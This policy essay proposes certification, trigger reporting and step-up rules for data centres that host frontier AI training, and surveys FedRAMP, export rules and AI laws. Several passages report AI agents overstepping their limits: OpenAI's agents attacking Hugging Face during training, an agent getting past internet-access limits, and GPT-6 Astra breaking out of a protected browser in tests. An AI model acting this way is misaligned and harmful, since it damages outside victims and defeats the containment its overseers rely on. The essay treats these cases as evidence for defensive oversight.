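These incidents are strong evidence that a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. An authority that waited for a product launch or a change in the host would have missed them. The incidents are weaker evidence about weight theft, because an agent that can reach an outside website can't necessarily send out terabytes of weights. But the barriers that confine an agent often also keep the weights in, so a failure is a good reason to examine those barriers.

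FedRAMP's reporting rules might not have covered the July attack, even if the agents had been running on a certified service. FedRAMP defines an incident to include violations of law and of acceptable use policies, which describes the attack well enough. But the provider would have had to report it only if it affected agency data or was likely to. Australia's catch-all for circumstances that "may adversely affect security or operations" might have applied.

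OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers nine days after the attack began, so even a one-hour deadline running from that discovery would not have produced a report until 20 July. The victim knew about the attack earlier. A scheme for training hosts should therefore let outside victims report directly to the authority, which could ask every developer running similar tests to check its logs.

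### A trigger table for training hosts

The table below is a proposed design that no government uses. It builds on the earlier suggestion of a certificate for the site and a separate approval for each run. Changes at the provider mainly reopen the site certificate, changes in the run mainly reopen that run's approval, and outside events can reopen both.

The lightest consequence is a notification to the authority, which records the event while work continues. In a targeted review, an assessor examines only what the event affects, ideally within 10 business days. Full re-certification means assessing the whole site again.

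| Source | Event | How it comes to light | Who reports | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | New controlling owner or large foreign stake | Company records | Provider | 30 business days before the sale closes | Prior approval; full re-certification if control changes |
| Provider | Run extends to a new site | Provider's plans | Provider | 30 business days before weights arrive | Full assessment of the new site; targeted review of the links |
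| Provider | New management plane | Plans and automated configuration checks | Provider | 30 and 10 business days before; 5 after | Targeted review before it controls machines holding weights |
| Run | Computation passes 10^26 operations, or exceeds the approved total by 25% | Provider's usage records | Provider | 2 business days | Notify at 10^26; targeted review if over the approved total |
| Run | Evaluation crosses the tier's danger threshold | Tests by the developer or an independent evaluator | Whoever ran the test | 24 hours | Targeted review of the run's tier |
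| Run | New training stage | Developer's schedule | Developer | 10 business days before | Notify, with fresh test results |
| Run | Model gets new tools or internet access | Permission records and the provider's outer network | Developer | 10 business days before | Targeted review of the isolation |
| Run | Model acts outside its permitted limits | Logs, network monitoring or a victim | Developer or provider, whichever learns first | 1 hour from first suspicion | Cut outside access; targeted review |
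| Outside world | Intrusion | Security monitoring or another victim | Provider or developer | 15 minutes to 1 hour, depending on tier | Targeted review; full re-certification if the intruder controlled the management plane |
| Outside world | New threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies, researchers or suppliers | Authority tells providers | Provider replies in 2 business days | Targeted review of exposed hosts |

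A site needs full re-certification only after a change of control or a compromise of its management plane. Either event casts doubt on nearly everything an assessor has already checked. A new owner can replace the staff and procedures, and an intruder in the management plane could have falsified the readings the assessor relied on. For most other events, a targeted review is quicker and probably finds as much.

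A change of ownership is the clearest case for prior approval, because the authority can't undo a sale after the buyer has copied the weights. The deadlines for new training stages and tools are shorter because a six-week wait would stall the training run. A developer shouldn't need a separate review for every small tool. The authority could approve a list of tools in advance, including a calculator and a code editor inside the sandbox, and review only tools that let the model affect something outside the sandbox.

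Threat intelligence goes from the authority to the providers, unlike the other reports, which go from the providers to the authority. The authority may learn that a foreign intelligence service is targeting a certain brand of server controller, but only the providers know whether they use it. A partial precedent is the notice FedRAMP published in February 2026 about an emergency directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on weaknesses in a Cisco networking product. Classified intelligence would be harder to share, because some of the provider's staff would need clearances to read the warning.

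In a targeted review, reviewers might conclude that a training run needs more protection than its host can give. The decision about what to do with the run is then separate from the decision about whether to reopen the certificate.

### Events the table could miss

The table compares the run with the total the authority approved, because a monthly threshold could miss gradual growth. If a provider had to report only months when the cluster grew by more than 25%, it could add 20% every month without reporting anything and almost triple the cluster in six months (1.2^6 = 2.99). The same principle should apply to test results, since a model can improve slightly at each checkpoint and a great deal over the whole run. FedRAMP's questions could also miss gradual change, because a provider applies them to one change at a time and several adaptive changes could add up to a transformative one.

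The delay before anybody notices a new ability could be much longer than the reporting deadline. If the model might gain the ability at any time between tests, the average delay is

half the time between tests + length of the test + reporting time

With a test every 14 days that takes five days to run and one day to report, the average delay before the authority knows is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 days, and the longest is 20. Testing every week would cut the average by three and a half days, while reducing the reporting deadline to one hour would save only about a day. An authority that wants to know sooner should therefore focus on testing more often, perhaps with a short automated test of every checkpoint and a full test every fortnight.

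Some events could also be dangerous in combination even if none of them would reopen the certificate alone. A new maintenance contractor and a new internet connection may each be harmless, but together they could give one person access to the weights and a way to send them out. Assessors would have to look for such combinations during the yearly assessment. That assessment also remains necessary for finding undetected intruders, because a trigger only works after somebody detects the event.

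### False alarms

Test scores vary by chance, so frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose a safe checkpoint has a 5% chance of scoring above the danger threshold. If the developer tests 20 safe checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Requiring a second test to confirm the result would reduce this to about 5%, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. But it would also raise the chance of missing a dangerous model. If each test detects such a model 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time. Two tests with the same questions and tools would tend to produce the same errors, so the second test should differ from the first.

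A reasonable compromise is to take minor precautions after the first alarm and leave the more disruptive decision until after the second test. For example, the provider could stop new copies of the checkpoint from leaving the cluster while training continues. If the two test results disagreed, an independent evaluator could examine the checkpoint before the restrictions ended.

Compute triggers should cause fewer disputes because they are based on the provider's own records. The table requires only a notice at 10^26 operations, so an unnecessary alarm at that threshold does little harm.

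### Reasons not to test or report

To discourage developers from putting off tests, the authority could adapt FedRAMP's rule for unrated incidents and treat any model with an overdue test as having crossed the threshold. Skipping a test would then be at least as bad for the developer as failing it. The due dates should depend partly on the amount of computation used, since the provider measures that and the developer can't easily withhold the figure.

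This rule does nothing about tests that a developer runs on time but with poor tools. Spot checks by independent evaluators would help, and the penalty for concealment would have to reflect how often those checks succeed. Suppose that tightening security costs the developer $25 million, and that the authority would discover a concealed crossing 20% of the time. A developer caught hiding the result pays the $25 million anyway, plus a fine F. Concealment is the more expensive choice if

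0.2 × (25 + F) > 25

so the fine would have to exceed $100 million. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a fine of just over $25 million would be enough. More spot checks would probably be easier for a legislature to accept than enormous fines.

Providers can avoid reopening a certificate by describing a large change as several routine ones or by giving a new training stage an old name. The definitions of reopening events should therefore depend on facts an outsider can check. For example, "new training stage" could mean the first time the model learns from attempting tasks, whatever the developer calls it. The authority could also ask for a random sample of the changes each provider classified as routine.

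FedRAMP must periodically review how providers follow its incident rules, and a lack of reports is one reason for a review. This is useful for training hosts, because a provider that reports no incidents on a large cluster for a year may not be looking for them. However, FedRAMP allows three months to correct missing procedures, and a training run could finish in that time. A training host should have to fix its procedures before it accepts another run.

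Publicity can also affect whether companies report. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace has displayed a history of events for each certificate, a marker for corrective action plans, and a status called "In Remediation". This puts pressure on careless providers. But if the authority published every honest report from a training host, companies would have a reason to report less, and thieves would learn which sites had security problems. The authority could publish events that providers reported late or concealed, as a penalty, and keep prompt reports confidential until the provider had fixed the problem.

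### Too many notices to read

Broader reporting duties don't necessarily give the authority more information. Under FedRAMP's old rules, providers had to report every security incident, however minor, within one hour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Proposes Major Overhaul of Incident Reporting Requirements, Solicits Feedback* (2026), FedRAMP believed providers often reported too few incidents because the rules were too broad and unclear. The 2026 rules narrowed the definition from incidents that could affect agency data to those likely to affect it, and gave providers more time to report less serious ones.

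An authority for training hosts would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose there are ten hosts, and each replaces three broken machines a day. If every replacement required a notice, the authority would receive about 11,000 a year, nearly all of them useless. Suppose instead that only the events in the trigger table required notices, and that they produced 40 per host, or 400 a year. If a quarter of those led to a targeted review, and each review took one person two weeks, the reviews would occupy between four and five full-time employees. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the workload is manageable if routine maintenance does not have to be reported.

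Notices would often arrive in clusters. One flaw in a widely used chip could require a review at all ten hosts in the same week, and a new training stage often brings new tools and more computation, so one run could produce several notices at once. The authority could combine related notices about a run into a single review. FedRAMP already requires machine-readable notices, which would help staff sort them and find similar events at different hosts. The authority should also staff a telephone line at all hours for reports of an intrusion or an agent acting outside its limits, because a one-hour deadline achieves little if a report sent on a weekend goes unread until Monday.

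## What happens when a run outgrows its host's tier

If a review finds that a training run needs more protection than its host can give, the developer could pause the run, continue it for a limited time under extra controls, move it to a site with a higher certificate, or end it. No existing scheme lets a certifying authority make this decision for a private developer's model. A sensible arrangement would let the authority rule out the options that are too dangerous and let the developer choose from the rest, because the developer knows best what it would lose under each.

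| Choice | Who would decide | What happens to existing checkpoints | New exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Developer, or the authority if the developer refuses | They stay on the host's disks | Little, but the old exposure continues |
| Continue under extra controls | Authority, for a fixed period | They stay, and new ones join them | Each new checkpoint may be more dangerous than the last |
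| Move | Developer proposes, authority approves the destination | Developer copies them to the new site, then deletes the originals | Two sites hold the weights for a while, and thieves can attack the transfer |
| End | Developer, or the authority as a last resort | Developer deletes them or locks them away | Someone may keep a hidden copy |

### Pause, continue, move or end

A developer can pause a run quickly and without anyone's permission. The model stops gaining abilities, and any agents in training stop acting on other systems. But the stored weights are as easy to steal as before, so the developer has to secure them separately. It first needs a list of every copy, because weights may be in the accelerators' memory, in backups, and on servers where researchers try out recent versions. It can then delete most of the copies, encrypt the rest and keep the key away from the host, so that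 a thief can't use a stolen file without also getting the key. This protection ends when training resumes, because the cluster has to read the weights.

Continuing the run makes sense when the host is only slightly short of the higher tier and can close the gap in days, for example by replacing a few unvetted contractors. In the meantime, the provider could cap outgoing data and the developer could remove the model's internet access. Because the model may keep improving while its protection is too weak, the authority should approve a fixed amount of further computation as well as a fixed number of days, and require another test before the developer uses up that computation.

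Moving the run works best if another certified site has enough free chips of the same kind. If a checkpoint and its bookkeeping take up 14 terabytes, copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours. Setting up the new cluster and checking that the run behaves as before could take much longer. The developer would want to keep the old copy until then, which gives thieves two sites to attack. It can reduce the risk by keeping the old copy encrypted, sending the key by a different route from the file, and deleting the old copy after a successful trial restart. The old host should also have to show that it has deleted its backups.

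Ending the run wastes most of the money the developer has spent on it, and the danger remains unless the developer also deletes the weights. Nobody can prove that no copy is left. A log of checkpoints would help an inspector look for copies, but an employee who disagreed with the decision could have made one that isn't in the log. It may be safer to let the developer keep one encrypted copy in a secure vault, because the developer then has less reason to hide one. The authority should order a run ended only if no available site can protect it and the developer won't agree to a pause.

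### The cost of waiting

Stopping a large cluster is expensive. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, the cost is

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 = $6 million a day

The total depends directly on the price. At $4 an hour, a six-week stop would cost about $400 million instead of about $250 million.

The developer or provider can recover some of this by using the chips for other work. The last column below assumes that this work earns back 60% of the price, but that the cluster sits idle for six days in total while the provider clears it and later restores it.

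| Length of stop | Cost if idle | Cost with other work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $84 million | $55 million |
| 30 business days (about 42 days) | $252 million | $122 million |
| 3 months | $546 million | $240 million |
| 6 months | $1,092 million | $458 million |

Any other work done during the pause has to suit the host's existing tier, and the rental contract must allow it. Running an older model for customers, small experiments, or another company's weather forecasts would probably qualify. New users would create another route to the paused run's weights, so the developer should encrypt the weights or move them out first. If the pause lasts only a week, the changeover would take nearly all of it.

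These figures leave out what the developer loses by releasing its model later than a competitor, which could be more than the cost of the chips. They also overstate the immediate cost to a developer that owns its cluster, since it has already paid for the chips and saves electricity while they are idle.

Whether a pause is worth the money depends on how much danger it removes. If a theft would do $25 billion of harm, a six-week pause that costs $252 million must reduce the chance of theft by at least one percentage point to pay for itself. The pause may not reduce it that much if the developer leaves the stored weights as they were, but it could still be worthwhile for preventing harm by the model itself.

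Extra controls can be much cheaper. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If inference made up half the cost of the example run, monitoring would cost $0.6 million a day, or about $25 million over six weeks. But this monitoring is designed to detect misconduct by the model, so it would do much less to stop a human thief.

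### Upgrades, downgrades and remedies today

Existing certification rules mostly assume that a provider plans its move to a higher tier. To upgrade under FedRAMP, a provider must submit a new application and meet every requirement beforehand. FedRAMP prefers that providers add the missing safeguards gradually while they hold the lower class. This process works well for a provider that wants to win new customers next year, but it has no faster route for when an existing customer's needs suddenly rise, and no intermediate status for a host that meets nine-tenths of the requirements.

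A Class C host may also be unable to upgrade to Class D for a while, because an upgrade counts as a new application. Rev5 applications end in June 2027, and FedRAMP may not have opened the 20x version of Class D to hosts with their own buildings by then.

FedRAMP recommends 120 days' notice of a downgrade or cancellation because it expects "severe negative consequences" for the provider and its agency customers. A developer whose training run outgrows its host's tier is in much the same position as those agencies, but without the 120 days' notice.

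When a provider falls short of the rules, FedRAMP usually responds with a corrective action plan, which lets the provider keep its certificate while it fixes the problem by a set date. Providers that failed the July inbox test had until 31 August to carry out their plans. Those that answered late had the same deadline, but FedRAMP agreed not to name them publicly if they submitted a plan on time.

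FedRAMP can also shorten a deadline when the threat changes. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive on fixing the most dangerous software flaws first. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) brought forward its own rules on such flaws by about six months, to 7 December. Providers that miss that date can continue under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, with a warning to all agencies, and then lose their certificates. The original timetable would have given them until January 2028. A fixed end date, a public warning and automatic revocation would suit a training host too. But even the faster timetable gives providers almost nine months from the announcement, which is longer than many training runs last.

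FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed a slower process for failures in routine reporting. After the first failure, FedRAMP would ask for a corrective action plan and tell all agencies. A third failure would put the service publicly into remediation. A fifth within 12 months would end the certificate and remove the service from the Marketplace for at least six months, after which the provider could seek a full new assessment. Missing a monthly meeting counts as a failure, so a provider that missed every meeting from January would keep its certificate until about May. That pace is reasonable for missed meetings, but an authority shouldn't wait for a fifth failure to control who can read the checkpoints.

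Australia relies more on contracts, including penalties that its Department of Home Affairs sets to cover customers' moving costs after a breach. Powers to terminate a provider's certification or order the provider to reduce a risk would belong in the Deed of Certification, which the department is revising.

Reimbursement would work poorly when a model outgrows its host's tier. The host hasn't breached anything, because it was the model that changed, so the developer would bear the cost unless the two had agreed otherwise. They could agree in advance to share the rent during a forced pause. If the host was at fault, a bill of several hundred million dollars might bankrupt a small provider, so the authority would need to require insurance.

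### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is the best public example of a model outgrowing the security around it. The trouble began in July 2026, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The company then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored more limited code execution and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume.

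On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days.

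OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on networks and tools, and stronger encryption and protection for the weights. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to environments that met the new standard, and that it was moving safety research first. It also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The changes had caused "great cost and delays", but OpenAI did not quantify them.

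According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put the new requirements in place. The runs held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not stop all work on the version OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the release to 3 September, at first only to certain organisations.

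The table compares these dates with certification timetables that start on the day of the first announcement.

| Process starting on 7 August 2026 | Earliest end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI restarts its large run | 28 August |
| OpenAI confirms the Critical rating | 1 September |
| OpenAI begins releasing Astra | 3 September |
| FedRAMP's 30 business days' notice before a transformative change | 21 September |
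| Australian assessment, at the average of three to six months | Early November to early February |
| FedRAMP's recommended 120 days' notice of a downgrade | 5 December |

OpenAI began its release before the shortest certification period would have ended. Requiring an Australian-style assessment first could have delayed the release by two to five months. The dates also support acting before the evidence is complete. OpenAI tightened security 25 days before it confirmed the rating, and a scheme that waited for confirmation would have left the model under the old controls for most of August.

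The case is much weaker evidence that a certified host could move up a tier in three weeks. OpenAI wrote the requirements, implemented them and judged whether it had met them. An outside assessor would have needed time to learn the systems and might have disagreed with OpenAI's judgment. On 20 September, barely three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access. Whether or not that was the same run, the new controls had not made such an escape impossible.

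The effects of Astra's abilities are also hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the two-week pause. OpenAI's main worries were criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. Its new controls included protection for the weights, but the case can't show whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. It also doesn't show how long a cloud provider would take to upgrade a building, because most of the published measures concerned software, networks and monitoring.

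### Provisional certificates

A provisional certificate would let a host keep a run for a short time while it met the remaining requirements. Two existing schemes have something similar. FedRAMP's Class A is a temporary certificate for low-risk pilots, and agencies that use a Class A service for anything beyond such pilots are advised to add their own safeguards. Australia gives some services a provisional identification number. Australian agencies can also extend a contract with a provider that is awaiting certification, but for only one year, with an option for a second. Two years would cover an entire training run and probably its successor.

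Temporary permissions often last longer than first planned. FedRAMP doubled the time limit for Class A before the class opened. It also removed a 12-month limit for companies in its 20x pilot and asked them to show progress at quarterly meetings instead. It has abolished the older remediation plans, called Plans of Action and Milestones, because it found that providers mostly used them "to accept weakness for an extended period of time anyway".

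Several of these decisions look reasonable on their own. For example, a pilot company shouldn't lose its certificate because the permanent rules arrived late. But such decisions can lead to outcomes like the approval of Microsoft's GCC High, which agencies already depended on. FedRAMP attached what Schneier (2026), in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*, quotes ProPublica as calling a "buyer beware" notice. Such a warning can help an agency choose a service, but it doesn't protect the public from the theft of a dangerous model.

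A training host could get one extension after another in the same way. Suppose the weaker site adds a 1% chance of theft each month. An authority might accept that risk to avoid stopping a run that costs $6 million a day, then face the same argument a month later. After a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

1 − 0.99^12 = 11%

The authority should therefore judge each request by the total time the run has spent below its required tier. A provisional certificate could have the same limits as the extension suggested for a late renewal. It would last 60 days and cover one run, which the developer would not be allowed to enlarge, because a larger run would be more valuable and the next request even harder to refuse. After 60 days, the certificate would expire automatically, with the run stopped and the weights encrypted. If the authority allowed any extension, a different official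 should decide on it and publish the reasons once it was safe to do so.

### Step-up plans and reserved capacity

A host has less need of a provisional certificate if the authority has already approved its plan for moving up. This works best at a site built for the higher tier but run under looser rules. Before training starts, the provider and developer would write down every change they would make, who could order it, and how long it would take. An assessor would then watch a rehearsal. A plan might look like this:

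1. Within an hour, the provider cuts the model's internet access and stops new copies of the weights from leaving the cluster.
2. Within a day, the developer replaces the encryption keys and removes access for everyone who doesn't need it.
3. Within three days, only staff vetted for the higher tier may enter the building or use the management plane.
4. Within ten business days, an assessor confirms the changes, and the higher certificate takes effect.

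If the host missed a deadline, the run would pause automatically. In the table's example, a two-week pause would cost the developer $84 million, so both companies would have a strong reason to rehearse properly.

OpenAI's experience suggests that writing the plan early would save time. The company defined stronger requirements for its research workloads in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while much of the work was waiting for them. FedRAMP's preferred way of upgrading would allow early preparation, since a Class C host can meet the Class D requirements before it applies. But FedRAMP accepts an independent assessment for only three months without an update, so the assessor would have to return during a long run. Even with a plan, a host can't add shielding or new chip features in ten days, so if the building lacks them, the developer has to move the run.

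A run can move only if a suitable site has room. A government or a group of developers could reserve one, but keeping 100,000 accelerators empty would cost about $2.2 billion a year at the example price. If the site took ordinary work that it could interrupt, and that work earned back 60% of the price, the net cost would be about $880 million a year. Each six-week stop that the reserve prevented would save $252 million, so it would have to prevent three or four a year to break even, counting only computing costs. Several developers might also need the site at once, because they use similar methods and their models often reach new abilities within months of each other.

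A smaller reserve looks like better value. A secure site with 1,000 accelerators would cost about $22 million a year at the same price, excluding the building and guards. It couldn't continue a frontier run at a useful speed, but it could store the weights and let evaluators test them while the developer found a permanent host. The site would be an obvious target if it held several companies' most dangerous models, so it would need certification at the highest tier from the day it opened.

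## What law could make certification binding, and on whom

A host will prepare step-up plans and report trigger events only if it has to hold a certificate or badly wants one. FedRAMP and Australia's Hosting Certification Framework rely on providers wanting one. The December 2022 law that codified FedRAMP regulates how federal agencies use cloud services. Australian providers sign the Deed of Certification to sell to Australian agencies. If a company rents 100,000 chips to a private developer and has no government customers, both the company and the developer can ignore these schemes.

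Government purchasing can reach some private training if the government buys the model. *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, a page by the compliance vendor OSIbeyond, says that the US defence act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI systems. The framework covers model weights and training data, and extends the certification that the Pentagon already requires of its contractors. A developer that wanted defence contracts might then have to protect its weights wherever it trained, though it could decide that the contracts weren't worth the effort.

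### Ways to bind a private run

A law could forbid cloud providers from hosting training runs above a set amount of computation unless they hold a certificate. Such a law would be fairly easy to enforce because there are few such providers and they already measure what customers use. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already use private companies to carry out security rules. Airlines, for example, must keep security plans, check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let people board.

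The law could instead require developers to train large models only at certified sites. This duty would still apply if a developer moved a model from one provider to another. The developer also always knows the size of the whole training run, which a single provider may not.

Export law can bind a foreign host that needs American chips, since the US government can deny it the chips. A government can also attach conditions to what data centres want from it, such as land, a grid connection or a loan. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 offered federal sites for frontier AI data centres, with conditions on security and on testing the models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

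The entries below are judgements about whom each route would reach.

| Legal route | Rented host at home | Developer's own site | Host abroad | Run divided between hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | If it wants agency customers | If the developer sells to the government | If it wants agency customers | No |
| Certificate required to host | Yes | Only if the law counts a company's own use as hosting | Only sites run by domestic providers | Only if somebody adds up the shares |
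| Developer must use certified hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer is within the law's reach | Yes |
| Export licence | No | No | If it needs controlled chips | Partly, if linked sites count together |
| Land, power or finance | If it takes the support | If it takes the support | Rarely | No |

A duty on developers leaves the fewest gaps. Adding a duty on hosts still helps, because a provider that could lose its certificate has a reason to turn away a developer that breaks the rules.

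### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest precedent for a binding certificate is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export rule that never took full effect. It built on the validated end-user programme, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, had opened to data centres in October 2024. A validated end user is a company BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without a licence for each order. The rule added a long list of security terms to the programme, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces.

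A validated data centre would have needed security consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine further controls from NIST's catalogue. The rule required companies to rate the weights of advanced models as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Every year, an assessor recognised by FedRAMP that had already completed a FedRAMP High certification would have had to attest that the site complied. The rule also barred windows in the server areas and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

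Other terms dealt with theft more directly. The company had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that reached them. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined connection, such as one for sending questions to the model. For a two-terabyte model, this restriction would apply to any interface faster than about one megabit a second. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country had to be escorted in the data centre.

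The rule also covered ownership, which other schemes handle separately. It took foreign control of a company into account and required the company to report even small stakes held by investors in China and similar countries. A validated company had to tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, and could lose its status or its supply of chips.

One clause came close to requiring developers to use compliant hosts. It allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to send controlled weights abroad without a licence if they stored the weights at a site that met the main security terms. The site did not need validated status.

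The rule did not control models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best openly published model, so the threshold would have risen as openly published models improved. It also exempted developers that deliberately published their weights.

No host ever had to meet the rule's main security terms. According to BIS, companies had a year from publication to comply. In May 2025, well before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removes most of the old one, including the export category for model weights. Without that category, export law has no obvious way to require a host to protect model weights.

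The Diffusion Rule shows that officials could write detailed, checkable terms for hosts. It provides no evidence about whether companies could have met them, what compliance would have cost, or whether the terms would have stopped a thief.

### Remote access

American export law has since focused on who rents the chips. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide large-scale computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

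That is far below the scale of frontier training, since 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at the rate used in earlier examples. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. It does not appear to set any standard for protecting the renter's weights.

Two of its features would suit a certificate for training hosts. First, it counts "linked" data centres together if they share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by using several buildings. Second, it can apply after the chips are installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre needs new authorisation if it later starts supplying restricted customers. This resembles a trigger event, because a change in the work reopens BIS's approval of the equipment.

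The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has uncertain legal authority over cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had even asked Congress for new powers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now argues the service has been illegal since 2023 if the customer is Chinese, but finds this claim hard to reconcile with how BIS enforced the law.

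The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the powers it wanted. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had still not passed it in mid-November (ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as access by a foreign person, so even if the bill passes, it will not cover an American developer that trains at an American host.

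The earlier plan to make cloud providers identify their customers had the same limit. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) explains that Executive Order 14110 based the plan on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with foreign threats. The rules the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would therefore have applied only to foreign customers. A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

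A certificate that binds domestic training would probably need its own statute. Executive action is quicker but hasn't been durable. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, Executive Order 14141 about six, and the Diffusion Rule about four before the government stopped supporting it. A company deciding whether to build a shielded data centre would want to know that the requirement will still exist when the building opens.

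### Security and audits in the AI laws

Of the laws on frontier models, the EU AI Act has the strongest security duty. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents that infrastructure can comply only with the cloud provider's help, so the duty reaches the cloud provider through their contract. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't define "adequate", and it requires no certificate for the site. A good hosting certificate could give the developer evidence of adequate security to show the Commission.

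California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit. A developer that breaks its published commitments faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, pausing a run on 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day, so the fine alone would not be enough to make a developer pause. New York's law is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to be aimed at developers. Under any of these state laws, a developer's auditor could inspect a rented data centre only if the provider agreed.

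California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by requiring annual audits of developers and placing duties directly on hosts. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to shut down that customer's work. Complying with these duties to know and control customers would not have shown that the host could keep thieves out.

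The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Several of them run large data centres, so an external auditor could examine hosting if the company asked. Amazon and Microsoft, which have hosted training for Anthropic and OpenAI, did not sign.

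None of these measures requires a company that only hosts other developers' training to prove that it can protect their weights.

### Who would escape

A developer with its own data centre could argue that it isn't a provider because it has no customers. Heim and colleagues want the law to treat a company's internal supply of computing like rented computing. Otherwise, a duty on hosts would give the richest developers a reason to build their own sites and avoid outside inspection.

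Training abroad is harder to control. A country can bind its own developers and cloud providers wherever they train models or build data centers. It can also set conditions for selling a model in its market, as the EU does regardless of where the developer is based. None of these rules would reach a foreign developer that trains at home on locally made chips and sells only at home. Training this way is already possible on a large scale. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

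Certification wouldn't need to cover such developers to be useful. Its main purpose is to prevent the theft of weights, and a Chinese developer's lax security doesn't make weights easier to steal from an American host. It is more worrying if a developer moves a training run from a strict country to a lenient one, because the same valuable weights would then be less well protected. The law can forbid such moves by placing the duty on developers, but placing it on domestic hosts might encourage them.

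If a rule counts each host's computing separately, a developer can avoid it by dividing a training run between several hosts. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their lists of customers near the threshold by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on both lists. Each provider would learn that a customer was also using a lot of computing elsewhere, but nothing else about its rivals' business. If the legal duty falls on the developer, whether the law applies no longer depends on each host's share, and the comparison can be used to catch developers that lie.

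### Accepting another country's certificate

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's certificate without repeating the assessment. This would help a developer that trains in two countries and save scarce assessors time. It would also reduce the number of people who examine the inside of a sensitive site.

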